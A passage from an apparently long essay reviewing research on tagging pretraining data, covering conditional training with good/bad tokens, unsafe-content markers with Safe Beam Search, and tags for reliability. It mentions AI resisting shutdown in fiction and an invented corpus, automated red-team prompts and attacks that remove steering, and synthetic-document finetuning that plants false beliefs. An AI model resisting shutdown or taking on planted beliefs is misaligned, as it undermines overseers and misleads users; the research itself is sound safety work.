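where $T$ is the topic and $F$ the format. It is 0 if knowing one label tells you nothing about the other and 1 if each determines the other, and here it came to about 0.10. They also let an algorithm group the pages into 24 clusters by overall similarity. The clusters matched the topics fairly well (0.46) and the formats poorly (0.13), and using 576 clusters hardly changed this. So a developer can't expect fiction to emerge by itself as a cluster. Somebody has to define it.

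That definition will have borderline cases. When the large Llama model had trouble telling comment sections from discussion forums, Wettig and colleagues merged the two categories, which made sense for choosing a good mixture of training data. But a developer who wants the model to take forecasts more seriously than novels can't merge those two just because a classifier confuses them.

Borderline pages are also common. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a web corpus in which a classifier labelled every document by register, a linguist's term close to genre, using 25 classes in nine groups. In the English part, 23.6% of the documents had more than one label and 2.5% had none. Another 18.1% were labelled only as narrative, but a narrative can be a short story or an eyewitness account, so even a confident label may not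 show whether a document is fiction.

Long books are also hard to classify, because the WebOrganizer classifiers can process at most 8,192 tokens at once. A novel of 130,000 tokens has to be split into sixteen pieces, or else the classifier labels the whole book from its opening alone. But when the book is split, the classifier might easily label a piece about the ship's engines from the middle of *2001* as popular science.

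How often do such classifiers make mistakes? Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained one to recognise medical documents, a fairly easy category. They report its F1 score, which is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where precision $P$ is the share of flagged documents that really belong to the category and recall $R$ is the share of the category that the classifier flags. It scored 0.941. The answer key came from a larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the score measures agreement between two models. For medicine this hardly matters, because almost anyone can recognise a medical article. For reliability it matters a lot. A false report in the style of a news agency could fool both models, and then the mistake would count as a correct answer.

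Developers already compute quality scores, but a tag based on one would largely reflect a page's topic and format rather than its reliability. The vaccine paper would probably score well. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for instance, rates pages by educational value. Wettig and colleagues copied the mixture of topics and formats that it selects, without using its scores for individual pages, and kept up to 84% of the classifier's improvement on their tests with 1-billion-parameter models.

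A tagger can flag documents on weaker evidence than a filter can. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the biology filter EleutherAI used for *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%, so over half of what it flagged was harmless. The filter removed more than 8% of the training data. Tagging those documents instead would have kept the harmless ones in the corpus, though with a misleading tag. As the arithmetic on wrong tags showed, an unnecessary warning usually does less damage than a missing one.

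### What it costs

TurnTrout estimated the cost of having a language model tag 15 trillion tokens, about the size of a large pretraining corpus. The assumed prices were 7.5 cents per million tokens read and 30 cents per million written, with one token written for every hundred read. In dollars, that comes to

$$15{,}000{,}000 \times (0.075 + 0.01 \times 0.30) = 15{,}000{,}000 \times 0.078 = 1{,}170{,}000.$$

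The essay gives $117,000, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The corrected figure of $1.17 million is still small compared with the cost of pretraining a large model on that much text.

Nearly all of the cost is for reading the documents. Writing the labels costs only 45,000 dollars, so asking for more than one label adds little. Three labels per hundred tokens, one for each property, would bring the total to 1.26 million dollars. The estimate leaves out the instructions, which the model has to read again with every document. If the instructions ran to 500 tokens and the average document to 1,000, the original total would rise to about 1.73 million, unless the provider gave a discount for repeated text. Prices differ widely between models, and with a model ten times as expensive the original total would be 11.7 million.

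By a common rule of thumb, training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token, and reading with a model of $M$ parameters takes about $2M$. Tagging a corpus therefore takes about $M/(3N)$ times as much computation as training on it once. Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a two- or three-word topic for each document, as tags for their 1.6-billion-parameter model. By the rule of thumb, this tagging takes 1.7 times as much computation as the training. They report that it took about 1,500 hours of processor time, similar to the training itself, and call the method impractical. For a model with 400 billion parameters, the same tagger would add less than 1% to the training computation. Classifiers as small as WebOrganizer's would add about 3% even for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, so computation is a serious obstacle mainly for researchers who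 want to test the proposal on small models with a large tagger.

### Tags on single sentences

No single tag can be right for an entire safety paper that contains an invented scenario. The obvious solution is to tag smaller pieces of text.

Rathi and Radford labelled single tokens, though their aim was to filter medical text rather than tag it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They picked out 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them responded unusually strongly. Then they extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. This was too slow for a whole corpus, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that uses the text on both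 sides of each token. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages and disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

Labeling individual tokens instead of whole documents made filtering far more effective. With 1.8-billion-parameter models, removing medical tokens hindered learning about medicine as much as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, while removing whole documents was equivalent to a factor of about 30. Much medical knowledge evidently appears in documents that are mostly about something else. The same is probably true of stories about AI, which appear in film reviews, interviews and lecture notes.

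A developer wouldn't need to label tokens by hand or have a sparse autoencoder. Rathi and Radford's token classifier was only slightly worse when they trained it on labels for whole sentences or documents. A similar approach might work for fiction, but fiction is harder to recognize from a few words. Medicine has its own vocabulary, while "The pod bay doors are closed" could come from a novel or a maintenance log, so a classifier would need to consider much more of the surrounding document. Labeling a sentence as fiction also wouldn't settle whether it is true, since a novel can contain the true sentence "Jupiter is the largest planet".

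Sentence tags would also lengthen the text. Adding one token to every 25-token sentence would make the corpus 4% longer, but a developer could reduce this by marking only where the tag changes, such as at the start and end of an imagined scenario.

Rathi and Radford also tried a method between filtering and tagging. They left the medical tokens in the text, so the model could use them to predict what came next, but they didn't train it to predict the medical tokens themselves. Models trained this way needed less further training to catch up on medicine than models that never saw the medical tokens. A developer could treat HAL's lines the same way, and the model would still learn something from them without being trained to predict them.

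### What the missed documents do

However good the method, some documents will slip through. Experiments on filtering suggest that a few are enough to undo much of the work.

In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 400,000 simple children's stories. They counted a story as a forest story if it contained "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals, and about 80,000 did. Leaving out all of these raised the loss on new forest stories by about 0.37 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 31% less probability on average. Leaving out 90% of them raised the loss by only about 0.09 nats, or 9% less probability. The remaining 8,000 forest stories made up 2.4% of the training set, but including them avoided about three quarters of the increase in loss caused by complete filtering.

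Other experiments had similar results. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a 64-million-parameter model from learning Spanish by filtering Spanish stories out of a bilingual set, but the effect faded quickly once even a few got through. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on data filtered after deliberately flipping some of their classifier's labels. The first few errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors made less difference.

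These numbers don't apply directly to tags. The filtering experiments measured an ability, and a model picks up most of an ability from its first few thousand examples. Tagging is meant to keep the ability and change only what the model writes by default, which depends on the share of forest stories in the untagged text. If 8,000 forest stories had lost their tags and every non-forest story was untagged, that share would be 2.4%. A model that learned its training text perfectly would then start a forest story about 2.4% of the time, far less than three quarters of the original 20%.

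The true figure could be higher or lower. A model trained on tagged forest stories has already learned how they go, so it might need very few untagged examples to learn that such stories also occur without a tag. But it might instead treat an untagged forest story as a tagged one with the tag missing, in which case the story would do little to change the model's default.

Cloud and colleagues saw something like this second possibility with gradient routing, the method from Turner's list that steers chosen material into one part of the network. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, deleting that part removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering out the labelled ones did. They suggest that the part trained on labelled stories also helps predict the unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. They call this absorption.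 The effect disappeared when labelled and unlabelled stories went through entirely separate modules. A tagged model uses the same network for labelled and unlabelled text, so absorption is possible, but the training doesn't guarantee it. Repeating the forest experiment with tags would take little compute, since the models are tiny.

Which documents a classifier mistags also matters. Cloud and colleagues could identify every forest story from its wording, whereas a real classifier will tend to miss unusual cases. A list of keywords, such as the blocklist that Tice and colleagues used to find text about AI, can miss a scene that refers to the machine only by a name. A classifier that relies on the style of a novel will miss a story told through a ship's log, with timestamps and fault reports, in which the computer refuses to be switched off. Such a story would probably be tagged "record". It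 is also the kind of fiction that most resembles the prompts an AI system gets when it's running real equipment, so it could do harm out of proportion to its small share of the corpus.

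## Trials with good, bad and unsafe tags

Researchers have mostly tested tagging on text that a program can score easily, such as insults, personal data, untidy code and dangerous instructions. The main trials don't use stories like HAL's, and the behavior they test is simpler than resisting a shutdown, but they come closest to showing whether a tag can stop a model from writing like the worst of its training text.

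### Good and bad tokens

Putting a code in front of a text to steer a model is an older idea, but Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, made it a way to pretrain on bad text without imitating it. They cut each document into segments (sentences in ordinary text, lines in code), and a program gave each segment $x^i$ a score $R(x^i)$. If the score reached a threshold $t$, they put a special token for "good" in front of the segment, and otherwise one for "bad". This worked much better than putting one token in front of the whole document. With $c^i$ for the token, the loss is

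$$L_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_i \left[\log p_\theta(c^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}) + \log p_\theta(x^i \mid c^i, c^{<i}, x^{<i})\right].$$

The first term trains the model to predict the tags, so it learns to predict when the next sentence is likely to be bad. Gao and colleagues avoided training their model on the tags in this way. The second term is metadata conditioning applied to each sentence.

Korbak and colleagues tried this on three tasks, each with its own scoring program:

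- For toxicity, the score was minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, according to a classifier called Detoxify. "Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.
- For personal data, it was minus the number of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details that a detector found, divided by the length of the text.
- For code style, it was minus the number of violations of Python's official style guide, again divided by length.

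The thresholds were strict. A sentence lost its good token if Detoxify gave it more than a 0.056% chance of being toxic, and in the other two tasks a single detail or violation was enough to lose it. This is the cautious policy that the shutdown example supported.

The models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters each. Korbak and colleagues trained them from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, using tags throughout training. The team left a random 1% of the segments untagged, which slightly improved general ability.

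To generate text, the researchers started with the good token and set the probability of the bad one to zero. For code, they let the model write a good token before every line and deleted these tokens afterwards. In the toxicity and personal data trials, they stopped the model from writing either token, so only the first sentence came directly after a tag. Keeping toxicity and personal data out of later sentences relied on the model's tendency to continue as it began.

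### What the good token achieved

Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. The conditional model's score was still falling when training ended. Even the ordinary model rarely wrote toxic text in this test, because there were no prompts to elicit it.

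They compared this with filtering, which dropped the documents with poor average scores and repeated the rest to make up the same amount of training. Filtering did well on conduct, and even beat conditional training on code style. To check general ability, they used text by much larger models, GPT-3 for prose and Codex for code, and measured how much less probable the small model found it:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{large}}}\left[\log p_{\text{large}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\right].$$

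By this measure, filtering did the most damage of any method in the personal data and code tasks. Conditional training was slightly better than ordinary training at predicting the last word of a passage, and it came closer than the other methods to ordinary training on a set of language-understanding tasks. It did worse than ordinary training on programming problems, where filtering matched ordinary training when the model had a hundred attempts at each problem. The case for tags over filtering is therefore stronger for prose than for code.

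Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of their training and continued training them with good and bad tags. These models did not match the ones trained with tags from the start on any of the three tasks. For personal data, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags added after 50% of training and 0.0023 with tags added after 90%. The comparison is a little unfair to the 90% models, because adding the tags made models temporarily worse. They took about 100 million tokens to recover, and the shorter run lasted only about 300 million.

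The researchers also had another language model write prompts to bring out the bad behaviour, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. Models trained with conditional training or filtering resisted these prompts best overall. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model, an insult, drew replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the conditionally trained model.

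But the scores kept rising from round to round without levelling off. For personal data, the worst prompt for the conditionally trained model was a row of five email addresses, which drew a score of 0.058 even with the good token in front. The worst prompt for the ordinary model drew 0.036. Five email addresses are strong evidence of what comes next, and a single token evidently couldn't outweigh them.

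All these scores for conditional training come from text generated after the good token, so they don't show the model's default behaviour. That behaviour probably resembles the ordinary model's. Without a supplied tag, a model that has learned to predict its own tags would write "good" and "bad" about as often as they occur in the corpus, and the untagged 1% was a random sample of the same text. Korbak and colleagues didn't need a better default, because their software always supplied the good token.

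### A tag scattered through unsafe text

Two years later, in *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested a tag in a much larger run, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter language model and a small classifier each rated the text from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher rating. In every segment rated unsafe, they inserted a marker for potentially unsafe content at random positions, with about 50 copies per 1,000 tokens. Safe text never contained the marker.

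The model learns to predict the marker like any other token. For a model that has learned this perfectly, the probability of the marker $\tau$ coming next is roughly

$$p(\tau \mid x_{<i}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{unsafe} \mid x_{<i}).$$

If the text so far is 80% likely to be unsafe, the marker has a probability of about 4%, and if it is 10% likely, about 0.5%. The developer can therefore use the marker's probability to estimate, as the model writes, whether the text is turning unsafe, whereas a good token sets the kind of text the model will write.

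Safe Beam Search uses this estimate while the model generates. Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of partial replies, extends each with several possible next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Before that selection, Safe Beam Search computes the probability that the marker would come next in each extended reply and discards the half of the replies where it is highest.

Suppose four candidates have marker probabilities of 4%, 3%, 0.5% and 0.25%. The method drops the first two, even if they are the most fluent. Because the cut is relative, it still keeps two candidates when all four are leading toward dangerous text.

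In theory, the marker could also improve the default without any special search. The chance that an unsafe passage runs for $n$ tokens without a marker is about $0.95^n$, which is under 5% for 60 tokens. If a passage was initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a good model should assign only a 4% probability to its being unsafe after 60 unmarked tokens. After a ten-token prompt, the figure is still 37%. The absence of a marker would therefore lower the estimated risk substantially in a long document but only slightly after a short, blunt request.

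### What the marker added

Maini and colleagues combined the marker with several changes to the data, so its effect has to be separated from theirs. They gave each pretrained model ordinary instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and all the models then refused nearly every harmful request. Next, they finetuned each model on school mathematics problems. These contained nothing harmful, but training on them undid much of the refusal behaviour, to a degree that varied widely between models.

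The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training. Each row from the third on adds something to the row before it.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0, the safest | 43.8% |
| Also text rated 1 to 3, rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| Also refusals based on text rated 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
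| Also essays on why such conduct is wrong | 20.0% |
| Also the unsafe marker | about 8% |

The changes to the data account for about 19 of the 31 percentage points. The last 12 came with the marker, presumably combined with Safe Beam Search, which uses it. That is a big improvement for one step, but the step changes both the training and how the model generates. Part of the improvement could come from searching over several replies instead of sampling one. A run with ordinary beam search would test this.

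Maini and colleagues also argue that the marker has to be there from pretraining. When they added it only during instruction training, to a model with standard pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics finetuning, nearly four times as many as with their method. But only the model with the early marker seems to have also been trained on the rewritten text, refusals and essays. Without a marker, the success rate was already lower for a model trained on that data (20.0%) than for one trained on unchanged web text (38.8%). Adding the early marker to the first reduced the rate to about 8%, and adding the late marker to the second reduced it to about 30%. The reductions are similar in percentage points, though the early marker's was proportionally much larger.

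Markers worked better at 5% of positions than at 3% or 10%. A test with 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects found no increase in needless refusals from the safety measures overall, although the paper elsewhere mentions a modest loss of helpfulness.

The second row of the table shows that a model trained on only the safest text complied with more harmful requests than one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without dangerous material doesn't learn how to respond to it. If so, developers have a reason to keep such text for safety as well as for knowledge.

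### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers then studied when these measures should begin. The models again had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One had the full set of measures from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% and 60% of the run, respectively, and a fourth trained on safe text throughout.

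The best starting time depended on how the model generated its replies. With Safe Beam Search, starting immediately worked best for both base models and instruction-trained models. This makes sense because the search depends on estimating the marker's probability well, and an early start gives the model more marked examples to learn from. Simple classifiers also separated safe from harmful text more easily using the internal activations of models that started early, especially when the data included markers.

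With ordinary sampling, which ignores the marker, the safest base models were those that first saw markers after 20% or 60% of training. The model trained on safe text throughout was the least safe, in line with the earlier result. This is the closest these two studies come to testing default behaviour, and it gives little support to the idea that more tagging improves untagged behaviour. It isn't a clean test, though, because the rewritten text and refusals were introduced at the same time as the markers.

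Sam and colleagues also provide some evidence that training only on safe text leaves a model with less knowledge. On a trivia test, the model trained with all the measures from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. Their averages over seven tests barely differed, at 37.2% and 36.1%. The model with all the measures was also more likely to answer harmless requests.

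Their schedule roughly reverses the selected cooldown discussed earlier, putting the selected, untagged text first. Nobody working on this seems to have put this text last, where it might do more to shape the model's default behavior.

### A Wikipedia address as the good tag

Gao and colleagues ran the only toxicity test here that compares a tagged model with an ordinary one both with and without a tag in the prompt. As in the test by Korbak and colleagues, they generated 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model and scored them with Detoxify. The prompt was either just the token that begins every document or "en.wikipedia.org". The tagged model had already been through its untagged cooldown. Both models were presumably the 1.6-billion-parameter ones from their main experiment.

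Putting the Wikipedia address in the prompt made both models less toxic, with a larger effect on the tagged one. With the address, the tagged model's toxicity was several times lower than the ordinary model's without it. Gao and colleagues give the exact scores in a chart. They don't claim that the tagged model was less toxic than the ordinary one when the prompt had no address, and there is little reason to expect it to be, since its cooldown used the same mixture of websites as before.

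The result still favours tags in one respect, since it shows that a tag's effect on behaviour can survive a cooldown. Only about one in 400 documents in the corpus came from Wikipedia, so a good tag can also work when it is rare.

The ordinary model never trained with an address attached to each document, so its response needs a different explanation. Web text often mentions Wikipedia, and the model has surely learned what kind of text usually appears with the name. Both models may also have improved partly because the address changed the subject, since encyclopedia articles rarely contain insults. A harder test would put the address before an insult and see how the model continues, as Korbak and colleagues did with the good token.

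### Toxic text without tags

Training on more bad text might even help if a tag or some other control can keep that text from affecting a model's conduct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this without tags, training 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up 0 to 25% of the total.

They had a theory about why this could help. A language model represents many more features of text than its internal activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features have to overlap. Li and colleagues measured how far a feature $i$ overlaps with its nearest neighbour as

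$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, features that were rare in the training data overlapped most, and the overlap fell sharply as the researchers added more examples. If toxicity is rare in the training data, then, its direction may be mixed up with those of unrelated features, and suppressing it would damage them too.

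In the real models, training on 4chan text made toxicity easier to detect from the internal activations. Detection improved by only about one percentage point on average, but more parts of the network became good detectors. Li and colleagues then used activation steering. They found the 30 parts of the network that best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and shifted their activations away from the toxic direction as the model wrote. The table shows toxicity on two sets of prompts, scored from 0 to 100, and loss on ordinary web text as a measure of damage to the model.

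| Model | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean data, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean data, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, adding 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected. With weak steering, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean one on both sets, and loss rose by the same small amount in both models. The strongest steering brought toxicity close to zero on one set, but it raised the loss to 3.23. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token about 46% less probability on average than it did before steering, which is a large drop. The benefit began to shrink once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the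 training data.

The pattern extends beyond steering. Li and colleagues also trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies, a common post-training method. The clean model then scored 38.9 on the ToxiGen prompts, and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5. Finetuning on good examples alone gave a much smaller difference, 39.3 against 37.6.

These results support keeping troubling text in the training data, since later controls work better on something the model represents clearly. Tags may also depend on a clear representation. But the experiment doesn't show that tagging would work, because the 4chan posts carried no tags, the model imitated them by default, and the improvement came from post-training or from an intervention that has to stay on.

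Li and colleagues also compared two tagging methods from earlier work by other researchers. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each sentence in pretraining, and the other adds a plain statement that the post is or isn't toxic. With the favourable tag in the prompt, toxicity on ToxiGen was 22.0 for the score and 19.0 for the statement, about half of the clean model's 41.4. The tags hardly helped on RealToxicityPrompts, with 28.3 and 30.1 against 31.2. Li and colleagues describe that set as unfinished texts designed to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2, an earlier model. As with the row of email addresses, a favourable tag did little when the rest of the prompt strongly encouraged the unwanted text.

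### Larger runs and stubborn tags

Castillo and colleagues address this weakness in the largest 2026 run found so far that tests whether tags can control what a model writes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, of which only 54 billion were distinct. Sam and colleagues used a smaller model but slightly more tokens. Gao and colleagues had trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with web addresses as tags. The largest trained on 80 billion tokens, but they reported only its knowledge and reasoning scores.

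Developers have used tags in larger models. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google had good results on toxicity in PaLM 2, a commercial model from 2023, after adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. The makers of Step 3.5 Flash, a large open model, also trained it with tags. Neither case is a controlled comparison of a model's behavior with and without tags.

Simple tags won't necessarily help a model learn better, even in a larger run. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models and found that with a finely graded quality score in front of each document, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. A coarse score made no noticeable difference. A developer who tags text only as good or bad should therefore expect better control at most, not faster training.

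Castillo and colleagues replaced the single tag with a long list of features, drawn from a vocabulary of 844, each marked as present in or absent from the next stretch of text. More importantly, the features enter through a separate part of the network instead of the prompt. The main part can read this separate part, but the text can't change it. An ordinary tag is part of the text, so enough text after it can outweigh it.

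They tested this by steering replies towards concepts from a general benchmark, not from a list of misconduct. An attacker then added wording to the prompt to remove the concept. In one version of the attack, another language model proposed up to eight additions. The 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while two stronger open models that followed a written instruction kept 26% and 19%.

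Those models differ in many ways, so a smaller comparison is fairer. Castillo and colleagues trained two models on the same data, one with the separate channel (412 million parameters) and one without it (399 million). After each of several attacks through the prompt, the first scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2, and the second scored at most 0.83 with its best steering method. An attacker who could directly alter the larger model's internal activations could weaken the steering about as much as with other methods.

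The 3-billion-parameter model was slightly worse on most general tests than an older model of similar size. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated data. Extracting the features took 5 to 10% of the computing budget, and would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining if all the text had been new.

It also applies only when the developer supplies the features. Otherwise, the model predicts them from the text so far and conditions on its own predictions. It learns these predictions from the frequencies in the corpus, so the prompt and the mixture of training text again determine its behavior. In the invented shutdown corpus, where an AI resists in 74% of the passages, the default rate of resistance might even exceed 74%, because the method picks the most probable features instead of sampling them in proportion to their probability.

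## Does a tag decide what the model believes?

The trials with good, bad and unsafe tags measured what models write, not what they take to be true. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, count a statement as internalised if the model treats it as true when answering related questions. Their example is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Any model can learn to repeat that sentence, but one that has internalised it would tell a tourist to go to Rome to see the tower.

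Two of the studies on whether a tag can keep a model from believing a text seem to contradict each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model absorbs less from a source whose earlier statements were wrong. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that a model accepts plausible falsehoods even from documents that open with a notice that they are false.

### Definitions from two sources

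Krasheninnikov and colleagues started with Pythia, an open base model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases, random strings such as "xyz", and finetuned the model on two kinds of example. A definition is a tag followed by an alias and a name, such as "xyz" and "Cleopatra". A question uses only the alias, as in "What did xyz do?", and is followed by its answer, "Queen". Definitions and questions never appear in the same example, so the model can connect them only through out-of-context learning.

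The two tags are random six-character strings, so the model has to learn which one marks reliable definitions. In the first stage of finetuning, about 1,000 definitions have the reliable tag, and the answers always fit them. One defines xyz as Cleopatra, and the answers about xyz include "Queen" and "Egypt". Another 1,000 definitions have the unreliable tag, and the answers never fit them. One defines abc as Socrates, but the answers describe abc as a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century.

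The second stage contains only definitions of new aliases. For example, bgn is defined as Darwin under the reliable tag, and qwe is defined as Curie under the unreliable tag. This time every definition is correct, whichever tag it has. When the researchers then asked questions about the new aliases, the model answered correctly more often for those defined under the reliable tag. In the paper's illustration, it calls bgn a scientist but calls qwe a king, which is a reasonable guess because so much of its training data was about royalty.

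Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. The model learns from earlier data which tags mark useful text, then absorbs later text with those tags more strongly. They ran the experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and groupings, and describe the differences as small but significant.

The training loss was about the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had evidently learned equally well that the unreliable source calls qwe Curie. But it made less use of this when answering untagged questions. This is close to what the tagging proposal is meant to achieve, although the definitions were single lines and the difference was one of degree.

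The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Part of that growth probably comes from the test itself. A model can only detect that the unreliable source is wrong about abc if it has learned that Socrates didn't live in the UK, and larger models learn more such facts. The researchers also found a weak effect in a tiny model they trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so the effect doesn't depend on pretraining.

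### When the tag outweighs the facts

In the main experiment, the tags always showed whether a definition fitted the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested tags that were sometimes wrong. When a tag gave no information about whether a definition fitted, the model ignored it and relied on the answers alone. The better the tag predicted the fit, the larger the difference between the two sources.

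When the tags were 95% accurate, they influenced the model more than the facts did. When asked outright for the name behind an alias, the model was more likely to repeat a wrong definition tagged reliable than a correct one tagged unreliable, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the wrong definition and supported the correct one. A careful reader would do the reverse, since a single answer placing the person in the wrong country is enough to refute a definition that links an alias to Cleopatra.

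This is a problem for tags based on a website's general reputation. The retracted *Lancet* paper on vaccines appeared in a journal that is usually right. If the result carries over to real text, tagging the journal as reliable would make the model absorb the paper's false claim more strongly, perhaps despite the later studies that refuted it.

The protection is also incomplete. An earlier version of the paper, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), notes that the model absorbed even the wrong definitions to some extent. After the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with a wrong definition than on aliases with no definition. The researchers found this a bit surprising, because using a wrong definition makes the training questions harder to answer.

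### An unfamiliar tag

Another result doesn't fit well with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. In the second stage, the researchers tagged some definitions with a random string the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers say they are unsure why. When they combined both stages into a single run, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

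On these questions, the model absorbed definitions under the new tag most, those under the reliable tag less, and those under the unreliable tag least. The 20 passes through the first stage might have made both old tags so familiar that new definitions under them changed the model less. Whatever the reason, the order is more consistent with the unreliable tag reducing absorption than with the reliable tag increasing it. A difference between two tags doesn't show that the better one increases belief.

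This may be good news for developers, because it favours tagging only the doubtful text. But every definition in the experiment had a tag, in some cases a new one, so the results don't show how the unreliable source would compare with ordinary untagged text.

### How a tag could change learning

In a summary of the paper, Krasheninnikov argues that the model learning to read the tags as "is" and "is not" can't fully explain the result. Knowing what a tag means would help the model when the definition is in the prompt, but it doesn't explain why training on the definition changes the weights differently depending on the tag.

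The team also tested whether the model responds to the meaning of ordinary words, by finetuning it on second-stage definitions alone, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random strings. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when the question asked for the person's name, but not when it asked about something like the country where the person lived. On questions of the second kind, telling the model that qwe is not Curie did not measurably reduce its tendency to answer as if qwe were Curie. Plain English had less effect there than a random string that had marked reliable or unreliable definitions earlier in training.

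A more technical explanation concerns gradients. Suppose the model takes one small training step on a definition, with step size $\eta$. The loss on a question about the same alias then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{question}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{definition}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{question}}.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the definition also makes the right answer more probable. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting better at the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had trained on the new definitions, and found that they were already more closely aligned under the reliable tag.

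That fits the result but doesn't explain what produced the alignment. One theory is that training in small batches favours it, since each step then uses only a few examples. The tag's effect weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, and it almost disappeared when one batch contained nearly the whole dataset. But the model's general performance also fell, so this doesn't clearly support the theory.

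Another possibility is that the model retrieves each definition when it answers and ignores those with the unreliable tag. To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations as it processed a question. In the standard setup, the classifiers couldn't predict which tag the definition had carried. The tag therefore seems to affect how the model stores a definition, rather than how it weighs the source later. If so, a model trained on tagged hoaxes might be less likely to repeat them but unable to identify their source.

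### Documents that open with a warning

Slocum and colleagues used notices in plain English, which a modern assistant can read without special training. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter assistant, on one claim at a time.

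They sorted the 24 claims by how plausible they would seem to the model. Egregious claims, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, contradict basic knowledge. More plausible ones include that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane and that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022.

When the documents carried no notice, the training worked well on most claims. A model trained on documents that gave the normal temperature for baking a cake as 450°F instead of 350°F used 450°F when asked to write code for a smart oven. Models also mostly kept the more plausible beliefs after a prompt told them they had just been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles.

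Slocum and colleagues then added a line to the top of every document, calling it a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. Another version described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All three versions reduced belief in egregious claims but hardly changed belief in more plausible ones.

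When the researchers asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the model could find the notice and correctly identify the content as false. During training, it either didn't use this ability or used it with no effect on what it absorbed.

This is a serious problem for reliability tags, because developers would most want them to work on plausible falsehoods. A model probably knows enough to reject a false law of gravity without a tag, but a false medical finding from a reputable journal doesn't contradict anything so basic.

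### When pretending prevents belief

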